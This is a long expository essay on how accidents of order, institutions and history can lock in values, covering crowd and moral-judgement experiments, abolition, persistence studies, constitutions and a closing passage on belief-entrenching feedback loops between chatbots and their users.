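In an earlier study, van de Rijt and colleagues gave zero, one or four donations to new projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. Projects that received four attracted about eight times as many further donations as projects that received none. But they attracted only about twice as many as projects that received one, a difference that was not statistically significant, and they were no more likely to reach their funding goals.

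### Knowing only who is ahead

Macy's political worlds did not correct themselves, which is puzzling if crowds usually do. The researchers compared the first, middle and last thirds of participants and found no sign that the worlds were converging. They thought the reason was the information participants saw. On the music site, each download of an unpopular song raised its count and so encouraged the next visitor to try it. In the political experiment, a Republican who disagreed with other Republicans usually changed nothing that the next person saw, because a statement changed colour only if the other party took the lead, and that required a long run of dissenters.

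Gelastopoulos, Analytis and colleagues (2024), in *The marginal majority effect*, developed this into a general account. They measured two quantities:

- **The difference in appeal, d.** This is how much more often people choose the better-liked option when both are equally popular.
- **The marginal majority effect, M.** This is how much an option's chance of attracting the next person jumps when it goes from just behind to just ahead.

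They proved that the less appealing option can hold a lasting majority whenever M is greater than d. Suppose that when the causes are equally popular, 45% of donors choose clinics and 55% choose prevention, so d is 10 points. Donors care which cause is ahead, but not by how much. If M is 20 points, clinics attract 55% of newcomers when they are ahead and 35% when they are behind. The clinics' share can settle at either figure, depending on who came first. If M is only 6 points, clinics attract 48% of newcomers even when they are ahead, so they can't keep their lead.

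Gelastopoulos and colleagues tested the rule on three earlier experiments that used separate worlds, covering politics and matters of fact and taste. It correctly predicted most of the cases in which the less appealing option stayed ahead. When M was absent or smaller than d, the groups generally corrected themselves. The mathematical result is only that a large M is enough for lock-in, so other kinds of strong influence could still cause lock-in when M is small.

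This also helps explain van de Rijt's results. He chose pairs of options that people found hard to separate, but the less popular option won only 31% to 41% of independent votes. The difference in appeal was about 19 to 38 points, which is a lot for a bare majority to overcome. On a question that most people's values leave open, the difference could be close to zero, and a small tendency to side with the majority might be enough to keep either answer in place.

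Applying "self-correction" to such questions raises a further problem. In all of these experiments, the better option is the one more people choose on their own. A group that corrects itself returns to that choice, which might be a shared prejudice. If people have no initial leaning, neither outcome counts as an error.

### Turnover and stubborn minorities

In those experiments, participants arrived one after another and the early ones stayed. Robert Jacobs and Donald Campbell studied what happens when a group gradually replaces all its members, in *The perpetuation of an arbitrary tradition through several generations of a laboratory microculture* (1961). They used an illusion in which a fixed point of light in a dark room seems to move. People judging alone typically say it moves about four inches. When they planted actors who said about 15 or 16 inches, the real participants gave much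 higher estimates than they would have given alone.

The researchers then removed the actors one at a time and kept replacing the longest-serving member with a newcomer. The inflated estimates persisted after the last actor left, so the remaining participants were passing the tradition on to newcomers. But each new generation's estimates were a little lower, and after four or five generations little of the tradition was left.

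The group was drifting back to what people see when they are alone, not being corrected by the facts, since the light never moved. A moral tradition might fade in the same way if newcomers share an intuition that conflicts with it. We have less reason to expect this if they have no such intuition, or if schools and laws support the tradition.

A minority can also end a convention much faster. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), Damon Centola and colleagues tested how large the minority needs to be. They formed ten online groups of about 20 to 30 people. In each round, pairs of participants saw a photograph of a face and earned money if they gave it the same name. Each group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added people told to always use the same alternative name, whatever anyone else did.

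The old name usually survived when these committed members made up less than about a quarter of the group, but most of the group changed to the new one when they made up a quarter or more. In Peyton Young's model of conventions, a convention changes only when enough accidental errors coincide. Centola's minority deliberately kept using the new name, so the change did not depend on such a coincidence.

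The result suggests that the first convention need not last forever, but also that a stubborn quarter of a group can choose the next one for everybody. The 25% figure probably doesn't carry over directly to moral norms. The participants had no attachment to the old name and lost money whenever they failed to match, whereas many people would defend a moral norm even when doing so hurt them. A norm with committed defenders of its own could be much harder to overturn.

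### Moral dilemmas in a different order

Order can affect a person's judgements even when she has no idea what anyone else thinks. Most of the evidence concerns dilemmas like these:

- **Push.** A runaway boxcar will kill five people unless Jane pushes a hiker with a heavy backpack into its path. The hiker will die.
- **Switch.** A runaway boxcar will kill five people unless Vicki diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one person.

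In a 2012 study, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman gave pairs of dilemmas to philosophers and other people. *The (un)reliability of moral judgments*, an informal review of such experiments, reports a sample of 324 philosophers, 753 other academics and 1,389 people outside academia. Participants rated each action on a seven-point scale, and the researchers checked whether each participant had given both actions in a pair the same rating.

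Among philosophers, 73% of those who saw a case like Push first rated the two actions as equally good or bad, compared with 54% of those who saw a case like Switch first. Philosophers were about as susceptible to order as everyone else, and those with doctorates and expertise in ethics were no less susceptible. In most of the kinds of dilemma that Schwitzgebel and Cushman tried, order changed the share of people who judged the actions equivalent by about 10 to 20 percentage points. The change was smaller in cases of moral luck, where two people do the same thing but only one happens to cause harm.

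The order of the cases also affected whether philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect, a general principle they considered later in the questionnaire. On a common reading, it holds that killing someone as a means to saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect of saving them. Of those who had seen Switch first, 62% endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who had seen Push first. The philosophers seem to have adjusted the principle to fit their verdicts on the cases. This resembles the process in the reflective equilibrium model, where a person who has reached a view changes her other opinions to match it.

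But the effect of order on views about principles varied by group and by principle. Demaree-Cotton (2014) reports in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?* that order had no significant effect on whether philosophers thought that killing is worse than letting die. Order moved people outside academia 7 points on double effect, in the opposite direction from the philosophers. Among people with doctorates in ethics, order had no statistically significant effect on any of the three principles in the study, although the difference on double effect was large, at 19 points, and a bigger sample might have confirmed it.

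### Learning, memory and instability

Zachary Horne and Jonathan Livengood objected that many of these studies may have measured learning. If a person rates one case before she has seen the other, she may learn something from the first that rightly affects her view of the second. They reserved the term "genuine ordering effect" for a difference that remains after she has seen all the cases. They also noted that order affects perception, yet we still accept perception as a source of knowledge. Order can also be evidence in itself, since a smile followed by a frown means something different from a frown followed by a smile.

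Schwitzgebel replied that specialists were unlikely to learn much about trolley problems from a short questionnaire. The question about double effect also came after all the cases, so the result meets Horne and Livengood's own definition. He agreed that an order effect alone doesn't discredit a kind of judgement. The size and frequency of such effects matter, and he thought the limited evidence suggested that they were large and common for moral dilemmas.

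The philosopher Regina Rini found the results puzzling for another reason. A philosopher who has taught trolley problems for years should be able to remember her answer, whatever order the questions come in. Rini suggested that the philosophers whose answers shifted might be those who had never formed a view, or who knew their views were unstable.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested this in a second study (2015). They asked participants whether they knew the cases and had a stable opinion about them. They also told some participants to reflect, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. Order effects were no smaller among people who said they knew the cases or had a stable opinion, or among those told to reflect. Rini replied that few professionals like to call their own opinions unstable, so these reports may not identify the people whose opinions are stable. A 15-second wait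 is also a very weak test of what reflection can do.

The learning objection applies to other studies too. In *Defusing the Regress Challenge to Debunking Arguments*, Yeo discusses an experiment by Liao and colleagues on a version of Switch in which the side track loops back towards the five people. Participants judged this case differently depending on whether they saw it first, after the ordinary Switch or after Push. Yeo points out that anyone who uses this difference to discredit the judgements must rule out learning, perhaps by showing that the earlier case contained no relevant information.

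Schwitzgebel and his critics, Horne and Livengood, all doubted that two dilemmas in a questionnaire would have a lasting effect on a philosopher's beliefs, and this agreement is the most important point for path-dependence. Schwitzgebel claims that her judgements are unstable, so they might go one way today and the other way next month. This instability doesn't fix anyone's values, but an accident could matter if she publishes her current view, builds a theory on it or signs a charter before she next changes her mind.

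### How often framing changes a judgement

Demaree-Cotton tried to work out how worried we should be. She collected experiments in which researchers varied the order of moral cases, their wording or the identity of the person acting, and compared the percentages who gave a particular verdict. If 88% gave it in one version and 66% in the other, she inferred that 22% of people would have changed their verdict in the other version. These are some of the order effects she collected:

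| Judgement | One order | Reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Lying to a friend about a car's defect is worse than lying to a stranger | 88% (stranger first) | 66% (friend first) |
| Diverting the trolley is acceptable | 94% (diverting first) | 78% (pushing first) |
| Pushing the man is acceptable | 46% (diverting first) | 48% (pushing first) |

Where the effect was significant, an average of about 80% of people would have given the same verdict in either version. The figures ranged from 60% to 96%, and only four of the thirty were below 70%. She concluded that framing effects are too modest to show that moral intuitions in general are unreliable.

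Her method probably understates the number of people who change their minds, because it counts only the net shift. People who move from "yes" to "no" cancel out those who move from "no" to "yes". With 88% in one version and 66% in the other, at least 22% of people must give a verdict that depends on the version, but the true figure could be as high as 46%. Researchers could narrow the range by testing the same people twice, far enough apart for them to forget their first answers.

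Demaree-Cotton raised two other uncertainties. The experiments don't show whether a 20% rate means that everyone is swayed a fifth of the time or that a fifth of people are always swayed. People outside the laboratory may also face several framing effects at once. If five effects each had an independent 20% chance of changing a judgement, only about a third of judgements would be unaffected, but nobody had tested how such effects combine.

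*The (un)reliability of moral judgments* reached a similar view of order effects using a different method. It plotted effect sizes against sample sizes, a common check for whether researchers have published only their most striking results. There were signs of this for order effects, but they still looked real. Studies claiming that disgust makes people's moral judgements harsher did much worse on the same check. The paper concluded that the evidence did not support that claim, and noted that several attempts to repeat the experiments had failed.

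The review also describes order as working like a ratchet, with people more willing to become stricter than more lenient. The trolley figures in the table fit this, though they come from a study with only 31 people in each group. First thinking about pushing the man made people less willing to divert the trolley, but first thinking about diverting it did not make them more willing to push him.

Research outside ethics suggests that framing has less effect on strongly held attitudes, such as those about abortion, and on issues that involve people personally. Studies of trolley problems may therefore overstate how much framing affects everyday moral judgements. They may be a better guide to questions like the donor's, on which thoughtful people often have weak or conflicting intuitions.

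### Brief effects and binding decisions

Most of these experiments observed people for only a few minutes. Philosophers in the 2012 study typically spent 40 seconds on the first dilemma and 34 on the second. Macy's team recruited for four weeks, but each person answered the survey only once, so we don't know whether anyone still held the same opinions a month later. Participants also had very little at stake and didn't have to live by their answers.

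The settings were also narrow. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of research on how opinions spread, notes that controlled experiments limit participants to a small set of options and fix much of the decision in advance. The donor, by contrast, can ask her friends for reasons, look for other friends or think of a third option. But her friends can also reward and punish her in ways that a number on a screen can't. Laboratory results could therefore be too high or too low as estimates of how much other people influence her, and the size of an effect in an experiment is weak evidence of its size over a lifetime.

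A brief influence can have long consequences if it reaches people just as they make a binding decision. Charles Plott and Michael Levine showed this in their own flying club, an episode behind *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978). They helped draw up the agenda for the club's decision about which aircraft to buy. After finding out what the members wanted, they put the votes in an order they expected to produce the fleet they themselves preferred, and the club chose that fleet.

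The club made a real decision about expensive equipment, but it did so only once and under one agenda, so we can't be certain that the sequence made the difference. Plott and Levine therefore also ran laboratory committees with different agendas. The agenda generally influenced what the committees chose, although the researchers' model did not predict every result.

The agenda did not need to change members' minds about aircraft to influence which planes the club bought. Its effect also did not depend on anyone remembering the meeting, because people who joined later would fly those planes regardless of how they would have voted.

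## What history shows about values and institutions that last

The members of the flying club could sell their aircraft and vote again. Laws and constitutions are usually harder to reverse, and some arrangements outlive everyone who chose them. Historical evidence about such arrangements covers far longer periods than any experiment can. Some local hatreds seem to have lasted for 600 years. Slavery is as old as recorded history, but it lost its legal standing everywhere within about two centuries.

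### How institutions hold a choice in place

Pierson uses "path dependence" in a narrow sense, for processes in which each step in one direction makes the next step in that direction more attractive. Arthur had listed four features that give technologies this property, and the economic historian Douglass North argued that institutions have them too. A state pension that pays retired people out of current workers' taxes shows how they operate:

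- **Set-up costs.** The government has to build a register of workers, a way of collecting contributions and a network of offices. Once these exist, running the scheme is cheaper than starting a different one.
- **Learning.** Officials get better at running it, and other people get better at using it.
- **Coordination.** Employers and insurers design their own pensions to fit around the state's.
- **Expectations.** Workers save less because they expect a state pension, and then vote for parties that promise to protect it.

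Suppose a country has spent forty years running a pension scheme in which workers pay for current retirees, and the government now wants to move everyone to individual savings accounts. Workers would have to save for their own retirement while still paying for people who have already retired. The scheme can therefore survive even if nobody still thinks it was the best choice.

Pierson adds another mechanism, which has no close parallel in Arthur's account of technology. People who hold power can use it to change the rules in their favour. A party that wins narrowly might redraw the electoral districts to help it win the next election by more. Over time its opponents may stop fighting openly because they expect to lose, and an outsider could easily mistake their silence for agreement.

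Pierson also thinks that mistakes are harder to correct in politics than in markets. A badly designed parliament rarely faces the kind of competition that takes customers from a badly run firm. Voters struggle to work out which rule caused which result. Politicians have little reason to make sacrifices now for benefits that arrive after they leave office. For example, Ronald Reagan's budget director, David Stockman, dismissed a long-term shortfall in pensions as "some other guy's problem". The designers of institutions often deliberately make them hard to change, because they expect their opponents to be in charge one day.

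Pierson cites Theda Skocpol's study of American voluntary associations as evidence of how long organisations last. The study covered associations that had at some time enrolled more than 1% of the population (or half that, for groups open to only one sex). Of the 40 founded before 1900, 19 stayed above this level for at least fifty years, which is a long time for a voluntary group, but only ten were still above it at the end of the twentieth century.

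Most of these mechanisms preserve what people do, whatever they value. Pierson believes that political beliefs persist in a similar way, because people notice information that fits what they already believe and filter out the rest. In his account, societies still change, but only within limits until something weakens the mechanism that keeps the old arrangement in place. The pension scheme, for instance, depends on having enough workers to pay for it, so a long fall in the birth rate could force a reform that people had argued for without success for forty years.

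### The keyboard that stayed

The QWERTY keyboard is the standard example of an accidental choice that lasted. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), Paul David traced it to the typewriters of the 1870s, whose designers were trying to stop the type bars from jamming. Typists learned the layout because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought QWERTY machines because typists knew the layout, so it stayed after the jamming problem disappeared. David argued that QWERTY had kept out a better layout, which August Dvorak patented in 1936.

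Much depends on whether Dvorak's layout was better. According to Interesting Thing of the Day's *The Dvorak keyboard layout*, a US Navy study in 1944 found that typists retrained on Dvorak became as much as 75% faster, but a government test in 1956 found QWERTY at least as efficient. The Navy study had serious flaws. Its two groups of typists were not comparable. It also compared the Dvorak group's speed on the first and last days, but used averages of the first four and last four days for the QWERTY group, which would make the QWERTY group's improvement look smaller. *The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) reviewed the history and the typing experiments and found "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY is inferior.

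Everyone in the QWERTY dispute accepts that the layout lasted, but they disagree about whether its persistence did any harm. If several layouts are about equally good, an accident in the 1870s could have settled which one we use, and that choice could last indefinitely without making anyone worse off. QWERTY would then fail one of MacAskill's three conditions for persistent path-dependence, the one about predictable value.

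In a later, more general argument that Pierson discusses, Liebowitz and Margolis hold that a bad outcome matters only if people could have avoided it with the information they had at the time, and that markets usually prevent such outcomes. For example, someone who owned a much better keyboard could give away the first machines, pay for retraining and recover the money later. Pierson accepts part of this for firms, but points out that nobody can patent a constitution and profit from it. He also thinks historians should ask why a society took one path even if nobody at the time could have chosen better.

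No test can settle a disagreement about values the way a typing test can compare keyboard layouts. This makes it harder to tell whether a value that lasted is a bad one, though some cases leave little doubt.

### Could slavery have survived?

MacAskill's main historical test case in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) is the abolition of slavery. He asks whether abolition was like the use of electricity, which was more or less bound to spread once someone had the idea, or like the wearing of neckties, which spread almost everywhere but could easily not have. He concludes that abolition was not inevitable, and that if history had gone differently, slavery might still be legal and common today.

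The historian Eric Williams gave the classic economic explanation of abolition in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), arguing that Britain abandoned slavery because its Caribbean colonies were becoming less profitable and free-market ideas were gaining ground. Wyman-McCarthy (2023) recounts in *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future* that research in the 1970s disproved the claim about profits, but that the claim about free-market ideas has held up better.

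MacAskill's figures show how much Britain gave up to end slavery. Just before abolition, its colonies grew more sugar than the rest of the world combined. Under the Slavery Abolition Act of 1833, the government paid slave owners £20 million, 40% of the Treasury's annual spending. Between 1807 and 1867, Britain's campaign against other countries' slave trading cost it almost 2% of national income a year. The trade was not dying out, since slavers took more captives across the Atlantic in the 1820s than in any other decade except the 1780s.

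MacAskill relies heavily on Christopher Leslie Brown, a historian at Columbia University and the author of *Moral Capital* (2006). In an interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Brown said he knew of no case in the Americas where slaveholders gave up slavery because it had stopped being profitable.

Brown argues that abolition took more than a change in moral ideas. Plenty of people in eighteenth-century Britain already thought slavery was wrong and did nothing about it, much as many people today feel uneasy about how farms treat animals but still eat meat. In his view, the American Revolution helped turn this unease into a campaign. Britons and Americans each blamed the other side for slavery, which made it a political issue. Opposing slavery then strengthened the Quakers' identity as a group, helped evangelicals make piety respectable, and gave Thomas Clarkson, a leading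 campaigner in his early twenties, a way to make his name. If the colonies had stayed in the empire, American planters would have joined Caribbean planters in resisting abolition, and London might have been afraid to provoke them.

Parliament banned the British slave trade in 1807, but emancipation was still uncertain. In 1824, the abolitionist Fowell Buxton would reportedly have been content to see slavery end within seventy years. But Parliament passed the Slavery Abolition Act in 1833, after voting reform had brought in more abolitionists and a large rebellion in Jamaica had persuaded members that slavery was dangerous. The historian Michael Taylor thinks emancipation could have taken decades longer. Two leading campaigners died between 1833 and 1838, and he suggests the movement might have stalled without them.

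There are reasons to think abolition would have come anyway, but they are not conclusive. The historian David Eltis argues that liberal ideas made it very likely, since people who believe in equal rights come under pressure to apply them consistently. But inconsistency can last a long time, as in the American constitution, which still permits forced labour as a punishment for crime. French thinkers such as Montesquieu and Condorcet also condemned slavery, but a visit to London inspired the founder of the main French abolitionist society, and Napoleon reversed France's first abolition law eight years after it passed.

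A second argument is that British industry no longer needed slavery by the nineteenth century. Wright (2020) defends this previously neglected part of Williams's thesis and extends it to the United States, where free farmers could have grown cotton efficiently on farms of any size. After two decades of war, abolition and Reconstruction, cotton prices returned to their pre-war level. This suggests that industrialists could support abolition without giving up cheap cotton, which must have made abolition easier to achieve. It doesn't suggest that slaveholders would have stopped voluntarily, because, as Brown notes, they also used enslaved people as servants, soldiers and officials, and for sex, and mechanising the fields would not have ended those uses.

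Abolitionism grew up at the same time and in the same place as the Industrial Revolution, and Brown says historians are still working out the connection. Most of the movement's supporters were artisans and professionals. Brown doubts that economic development explains abolition, but he suggests that anyone arguing that it does should look at these middling classes. They were rich enough to take part in politics but not to own slaves, and they may have resented those who did.

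Brown also rejects the idea that people reliably grow more humane as they get richer. Rome was wealthy and held vast numbers of slaves, and the richest countries in eighteenth-century Europe were deeply involved in the slave trade. Where attitudes did soften, the antislavery movement may have been a cause. He thinks disgust at whipping on plantations helped turn people against flogging in the Royal Navy, and that the campaign for women's rights grew out of the campaign against slavery.

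Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* objects instead that MacAskill credits moral change with results that came from revolution, war and paying off slave owners. This is a fair criticism of his emphasis. In Haiti, enslaved people overthrew the richest slave colony in the Americas, and in the United States it took a civil war to end slavery. But the criticism doesn't make abolition look more inevitable, because wars and revolts can fail.

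Brown has given different answers about how contingent abolition was. He told 80,000 Hours that the changes of the nineteenth century were "very unlikely" given the world of the eighteenth, though he admitted that nobody could prove it. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, he again rejects inevitability, but adds that he isn't calling today's global consensus against slavery unlikely or highly contingent. He also attributes much of abolition's spread to British power, and says that no country abolished slavery independently of Britain's example or force. Haiti is hard to fit into that claim, since its revolution began in 1791.

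According to Wyman-McCarthy, nearly all current scholarship at least implies that mass opposition to slavery was not inevitable. He adds that Brown emphasises the unusual moment after the American war, while MacAskill emphasises the choices activists made. A reader could accept Brown's point and still think that somebody would have taken advantage of the moment once it came.

The main difficulty is that abolition happened only once, in a wave that spread around the world. If several unconnected societies had abolished slavery for good, we could conclude that many paths lead to abolition. The lack of such cases is weaker evidence for the opposite view than it may seem, because Britain's campaign ended the conditions in which a second, independent movement could have appeared. If the first wave had failed, another might have come 50 or 500 years later.

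Those two delays would be very different for the people who suffered during them, but both would be brief compared with a future of millions of years. Brown claims that slavery could have lasted well into the twentieth century, which would mean that the date of its end was contingent by several generations. Historians have no evidence to settle whether it could have lasted permanently.

### Attitudes that outlive their causes

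Slavery ended after thousands of years, but some attitudes seem to survive long after the events or practices behind them. Economists look for such attitudes in persistence studies. A typical study maps an old event or practice and a modern attitude, then tests whether the two still match after allowing for other differences between places, such as geography and income.

*Persecution Perpetuated* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2012) studied antisemitism in a little over 300 German towns. When the Black Death arrived in 1348–50, many people blamed the Jews, and some towns attacked their Jewish residents. The paper uses these pogroms as a sign of how antisemitic each town was. In the 1920s, about 8% of the towns with a medieval pogrom had another attack on Jews, compared with about 1% of the rest. The towns with medieval pogroms also gave the Nazi Party more votes in 1928, wrote more letters to an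 antisemitic newspaper and deported more Jews after 1933.

The result is surprising because many German towns had expelled their Jews by the sixteenth century and had none for generations. Residents must have passed on a hostility to people they had never met. But the link is loose, since more than nine in ten of the towns with medieval pogroms had no attack in the 1920s. It was weaker in towns that had traded over long distances or grown quickly, perhaps because newcomers and foreign partners brought other ideas.

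In *On the Origins of Gender Roles* (2013), Alberto Alesina, Paola Giuliano and Nathan Nunn tested the economist Ester Boserup's idea that ploughing takes a lot of upper-body strength, so societies that used ploughs gave men the work in the fields and women the work at home. Societies that farmed with hoes divided the work more equally. They combined anthropologists' records of over a thousand ethnic groups with data on where their descendants live now. In countries whose people all descend from plough users, the share of women in the labour force was about 15 percentage points lower than in countries where nobody does, after allowing for differences in income and other factors. People with plough-using ancestors were also more likely to agree that men should have priority when jobs are scarce.

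Wealthier or more unequal societies might have adopted the plough sooner. The link remained when the team accounted for this by predicting plough use from whether the local soil and climate favoured crops well suited to the plough, such as wheat and barley, or less suited ones, such as sorghum and millet. They also found it among the children of immigrants in Europe and the United States, who live under the same laws as their neighbours but learned different attitudes at home.

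Neither study is clear evidence of contingency. If soil and climate determined who used the plough, rerunning history could produce much the same pattern of gender roles. Voigtländer and Voth treat the pogroms as a sign of attitudes that already existed, so we can't tell from their study whether a chance event in 1349 shaped a town's later attitudes.

Both studies concern differences between places, which can last even while attitudes change everywhere. In the United States, whose settlers came mostly from plough-using societies, the share of women in the labour force rose from about 34% in 1950 to about 60% in 2000, a change much larger than the gap associated with the plough.

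### Are the results real?

Morgan Kelly, an economist at University College Dublin, challenged the whole method in *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019) because neighbouring places tend to be alike. In Europe, for example, temperature, religion, diet and income all change from north to south, so almost any two of them will appear related on a map.

Suppose a study covers 300 towns in ten regions, and the towns in each region are practically identical. The study effectively has ten observations, not 300. Its margin of error should be about 5.5 times (the square root of 30) as wide as the usual formula suggests. A result that looked five standard errors from zero would be less than one standard error away.

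Kelly tested 27 persistence studies from leading journals. He replaced the historical variable in each with noise, random numbers generated so that nearby places had similar values. In most cases the noise explained the modern outcome at least as well as the real history had. In *Understanding Persistence* (2020), he tried several ways of allowing for broad geographical trends in 25 studies. The estimated effects typically fell by more than half, and most of the well-known results were no longer statistically significant.

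This is strong evidence that the field as a whole has overstated its findings, but it doesn't refute every study. Controlling for geography can hide part of a real effect, as it would if the plough influenced attitudes across whole regions. Some designs are also less exposed to the problem. Voigtländer and Voth, for example, also compared towns with others nearby. Studies of immigrants' children compare people who live in the same country, though their parents' countries of origin may still resemble neighbouring countries.

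Later work has mostly tried to repair the methods. In *Spatial Unit Roots and Spurious Regression* (2024), Ulrich Müller and Mark Watson showed that the usual corrections to the margin of error can fail when neighbouring places are very similar, and recommended first transforming the data to compare nearby places. Timothy Conley and Kelly published a revised version of *The Standard Errors of Persistence* in 2025, with a procedure that removes broad geographical trends, groups the remaining data into a few large regions and checks the result against artificial noise.

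In *Understanding Cultural Persistence and Change* (2021), Giuliano and Nunn examined why traditions last longer in some places than in others. They reasoned that inherited customs are more useful when children face the same conditions as their parents. Using estimates of the climate from 500 to 1900, they found that people whose ancestors lived through larger climate changes from one generation to the next now care less about tradition, and that their customs have persisted less. The study compares populations across the world, so Kelly's concern applies to it too. If the finding is right, persistence depends partly on how quickly the world changes, and a custom's survival through centuries of slow change is weak evidence of how it would fare when change is faster.

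### Short-lived constitutions and drifting values

National constitutions are often short-lived, even though their drafters usually want them to last and make them hard to amend. Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton collected the world's constitutions since 1789 for *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009). They found that half are gone within about 19 years, and estimated that only about a fifth last fifty years. By coincidence, Thomas Jefferson had proposed that every law should expire after 19 years, so that no generation could bind the next.

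The American constitution has lasted unusually long. If every constitution faced the same yearly risk of failure, with half failing within 19 years, the chance of any one lasting the 237 years from 1789 to 2026 would be about 1 in 5,700. Some constitutions must therefore be much sturdier than others. Elkins and colleagues found that they last longer when they are detailed, when many groups help make them and when they are fairly easy to amend. A donor who wants her charter to last may thus shorten its life by making it impossible to change, because trustees who can't amend it have more reason to get rid of it.

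Values can outlast the constitution that sets them out. Countries often copy large parts of the old constitution into the new one, and other laws can stay in force. France has replaced its constitution many times since 1804 but still uses the civil code that Napoleon introduced that year. Values can also change while a constitution stays in place. The American constitution has kept most of its original wording, but its protections have come to cover people whom the founders enslaved or excluded from voting.

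Surveys measure values more directly, though only for recent decades. In *Worldwide Divergence of Values*, Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev (2024) analysed the answers of 406,185 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022 and found that countries had moved apart overall. Many social scientists had once expected countries to grow more alike as they became richer and more connected. The divergence was greatest on values to do with tolerance and self-expression, where rich Western countries pulled away from the rest. Neighbouring countries, however, became more alike.

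Forty years may be too short to tell a lasting split from a delay. Imagine two countries where acceptance of divorce rises steadily from 10% to 90% over eighty years, but one starts forty years after the other. The gap between them would grow from zero to 40 points in the first forty years, stay there for the next forty, and then close. If surveys ended at year 40, researchers couldn't distinguish these countries from two that had diverged permanently. The opposite mistake is also possible, since countries that become more alike for a while may later diverge.

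Germany comes closer to an experiment, because it split into a communist east and a capitalist west after 1945 and reunited in 1990. In *Good-Bye Lenin (or Not?)*, Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2007) found that former East Germans were much more in favour of the state providing for people, especially those old enough to have lived under communism for a long time. But their views were moving towards those of West Germans, and the study estimated that the difference would disappear in one to two generations. The two halves had not been identical before the split, so communism may not account for the whole difference. Even so, 45 years of schooling, propaganda and policing seem to have changed people's views, though the change seems to fade within a lifetime or so once the institutions are gone.

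### One history and its survivors

Nobody can rerun the eighteenth century without the American Revolution. Brown believes that if Clarkson had died of smallpox at six, Britain might still have had an antislavery movement, but a different one. This is an expert's judgement, and if another expert disagreed, neither could test it. Cases like divided Germany help, but they are rare and tend to involve neighbours who trade, migrate and watch each other's television, so we can learn little from them about how far two isolated civilisations would diverge.

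Institutions that survive also get a disproportionate share of attention. People who wonder how long institutions last tend to think of the Catholic Church and the American constitution, not the many sects and republics that vanished. Persistence studies have a similar bias if economists test many links between the past and the present and journals publish mainly the positive results. Elkins and colleagues avoided much of the bias toward survivors by counting every constitution they could find, including those that failed, which is one reason to take their low figure seriously.

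Historians could also make the opposite error and miss the most successful cases of lock-in. If a value has won so completely that nobody remembers an alternative, they might not recognize that it won. They would have no rival to compare it with and no reason to study it.

Finally, the record is short compared with the periods that matter to longtermists. Suppose a tradition has lasted 600 years, like the antisemitism in Voigtländer and Voth's towns. If its chance of ending were 1 in 1,000 each year, it would have had a 55% chance of lasting that long. If the chance were 1 in a million, it would almost certainly have lasted. Its survival is less than twice as likely at the lower risk, so it is only weak evidence for that risk. But over the next 10,000 years, the first tradition would have about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving, and the second a 99% chance. Any forecast longer than the record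 must therefore rely on an argument about what causes traditions to end and whether those causes will continue. Some people expect advanced AI to remove them.

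## Feedback between AI systems and their users

Chatbots already in use might also make some values harder to change, without anyone intending it. Companies build a chatbot by training a language model on text that people have written, then adjusting it to give answers that people rate highly. Users ask it for advice and adopt some of what they read. Their later writing and ratings help train the next version, which advises people in turn.

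Suppose the donor and thousands of other people ask a chatbot whether adding happy lives is good. Its answer leans slightly towards yes, because slightly more of its training text did. Its users become a little more sympathetic to that view and write essays and posts that reflect it. The next version is trained on these and leans further. If this kept happening with each new version, a small and perhaps accidental majority could grow into a near-consensus. But the effect could also fade if the chatbot has little influence on people or they keep encountering other views elsewhere.

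### Counting the same evidence twice

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, worked out when a loop like this would entrench a false belief. In their model, one AI and N − 1 human users try to estimate an unknown number, such as how many lives a vaccine would save. Each round goes as follows:

1. Each user makes a noisy measurement and adds it to her earlier ones.
2. She combines her measurements with the AI's latest estimate and reports the result to the AI, along with how confident she is.
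3. The AI combines the users' reports into a new estimate and sends it to everyone.

In the second step, the user mistakenly treats the AI's estimate as independent evidence, although it already includes her earlier reports. She therefore counts her own measurements twice, the AI counts them again, and everyone's confidence grows faster than the evidence justifies.

The outcome depends on the weight the AI gives to each user's report, λ₁, and the weight each user gives to the AI's, λ₂. A weight of 1 means accepting the other's stated confidence in full, and 0.5 means treating the estimate as half as precise as stated. Qiu and colleagues proved that everyone's estimate approaches the true number if (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is at most 1, where N is the number of agents, including the AI. If it is greater than 1, the group is certain to settle on a false number. With 100 users and one AI, this happens even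 if both weights are just above 0.1, since 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1.

If both weights are 0.2, then after 20 rounds each user in the model is as confident as if she had taken about a million measurements, although she has taken only 20 and the whole group about 2,000. Later measurements hardly change her estimate, so the errors from the first few rounds stay in it permanently. If the group started again, different early errors would lead it to a different wrong estimate.

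The error is harder to correct than an informational cascade, which weak new evidence can break, because the users do not know that they are hearing their own opinions again.

But the condition is harder to meet than the example suggests. The AI adds up its users' reports, so 100 users with a weight of 0.2 each have a combined weight of 20. If it averaged the reports instead, giving each user a weight of 0.01, the product would equal λ₂. The group would then go wrong only if users gave the AI's estimate more than full weight. Qiu and colleagues also point out that people tend to give each member of a large group less weight, that users can check facts, and that an AI can gain some abilities without learning them from people.

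If each user has her own AI, the condition becomes λ₁λ₂ > 1, so a person could still become convinced of a false claim through talking to her AI, though different people might then hold different false beliefs. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) models a similar loop in writing style. In the model, writers who use an AI that learns from them either converge on one style or keep their own, depending on the set-up, and personalisation can preserve the differences.

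The theorem assumes that there is a true answer and that measurements are right on average, so, like the cascade model, it may not apply to the question of whether extra happy lives are good. The inflated confidence could still arise if the donor finds that a chatbot agrees with her. She may count this as independent support, when the answer partly repeats what she and people like her have written. Two groups that began with the same mixture of intuitions could become certain of opposite views.

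### Simulated agents and real conversations

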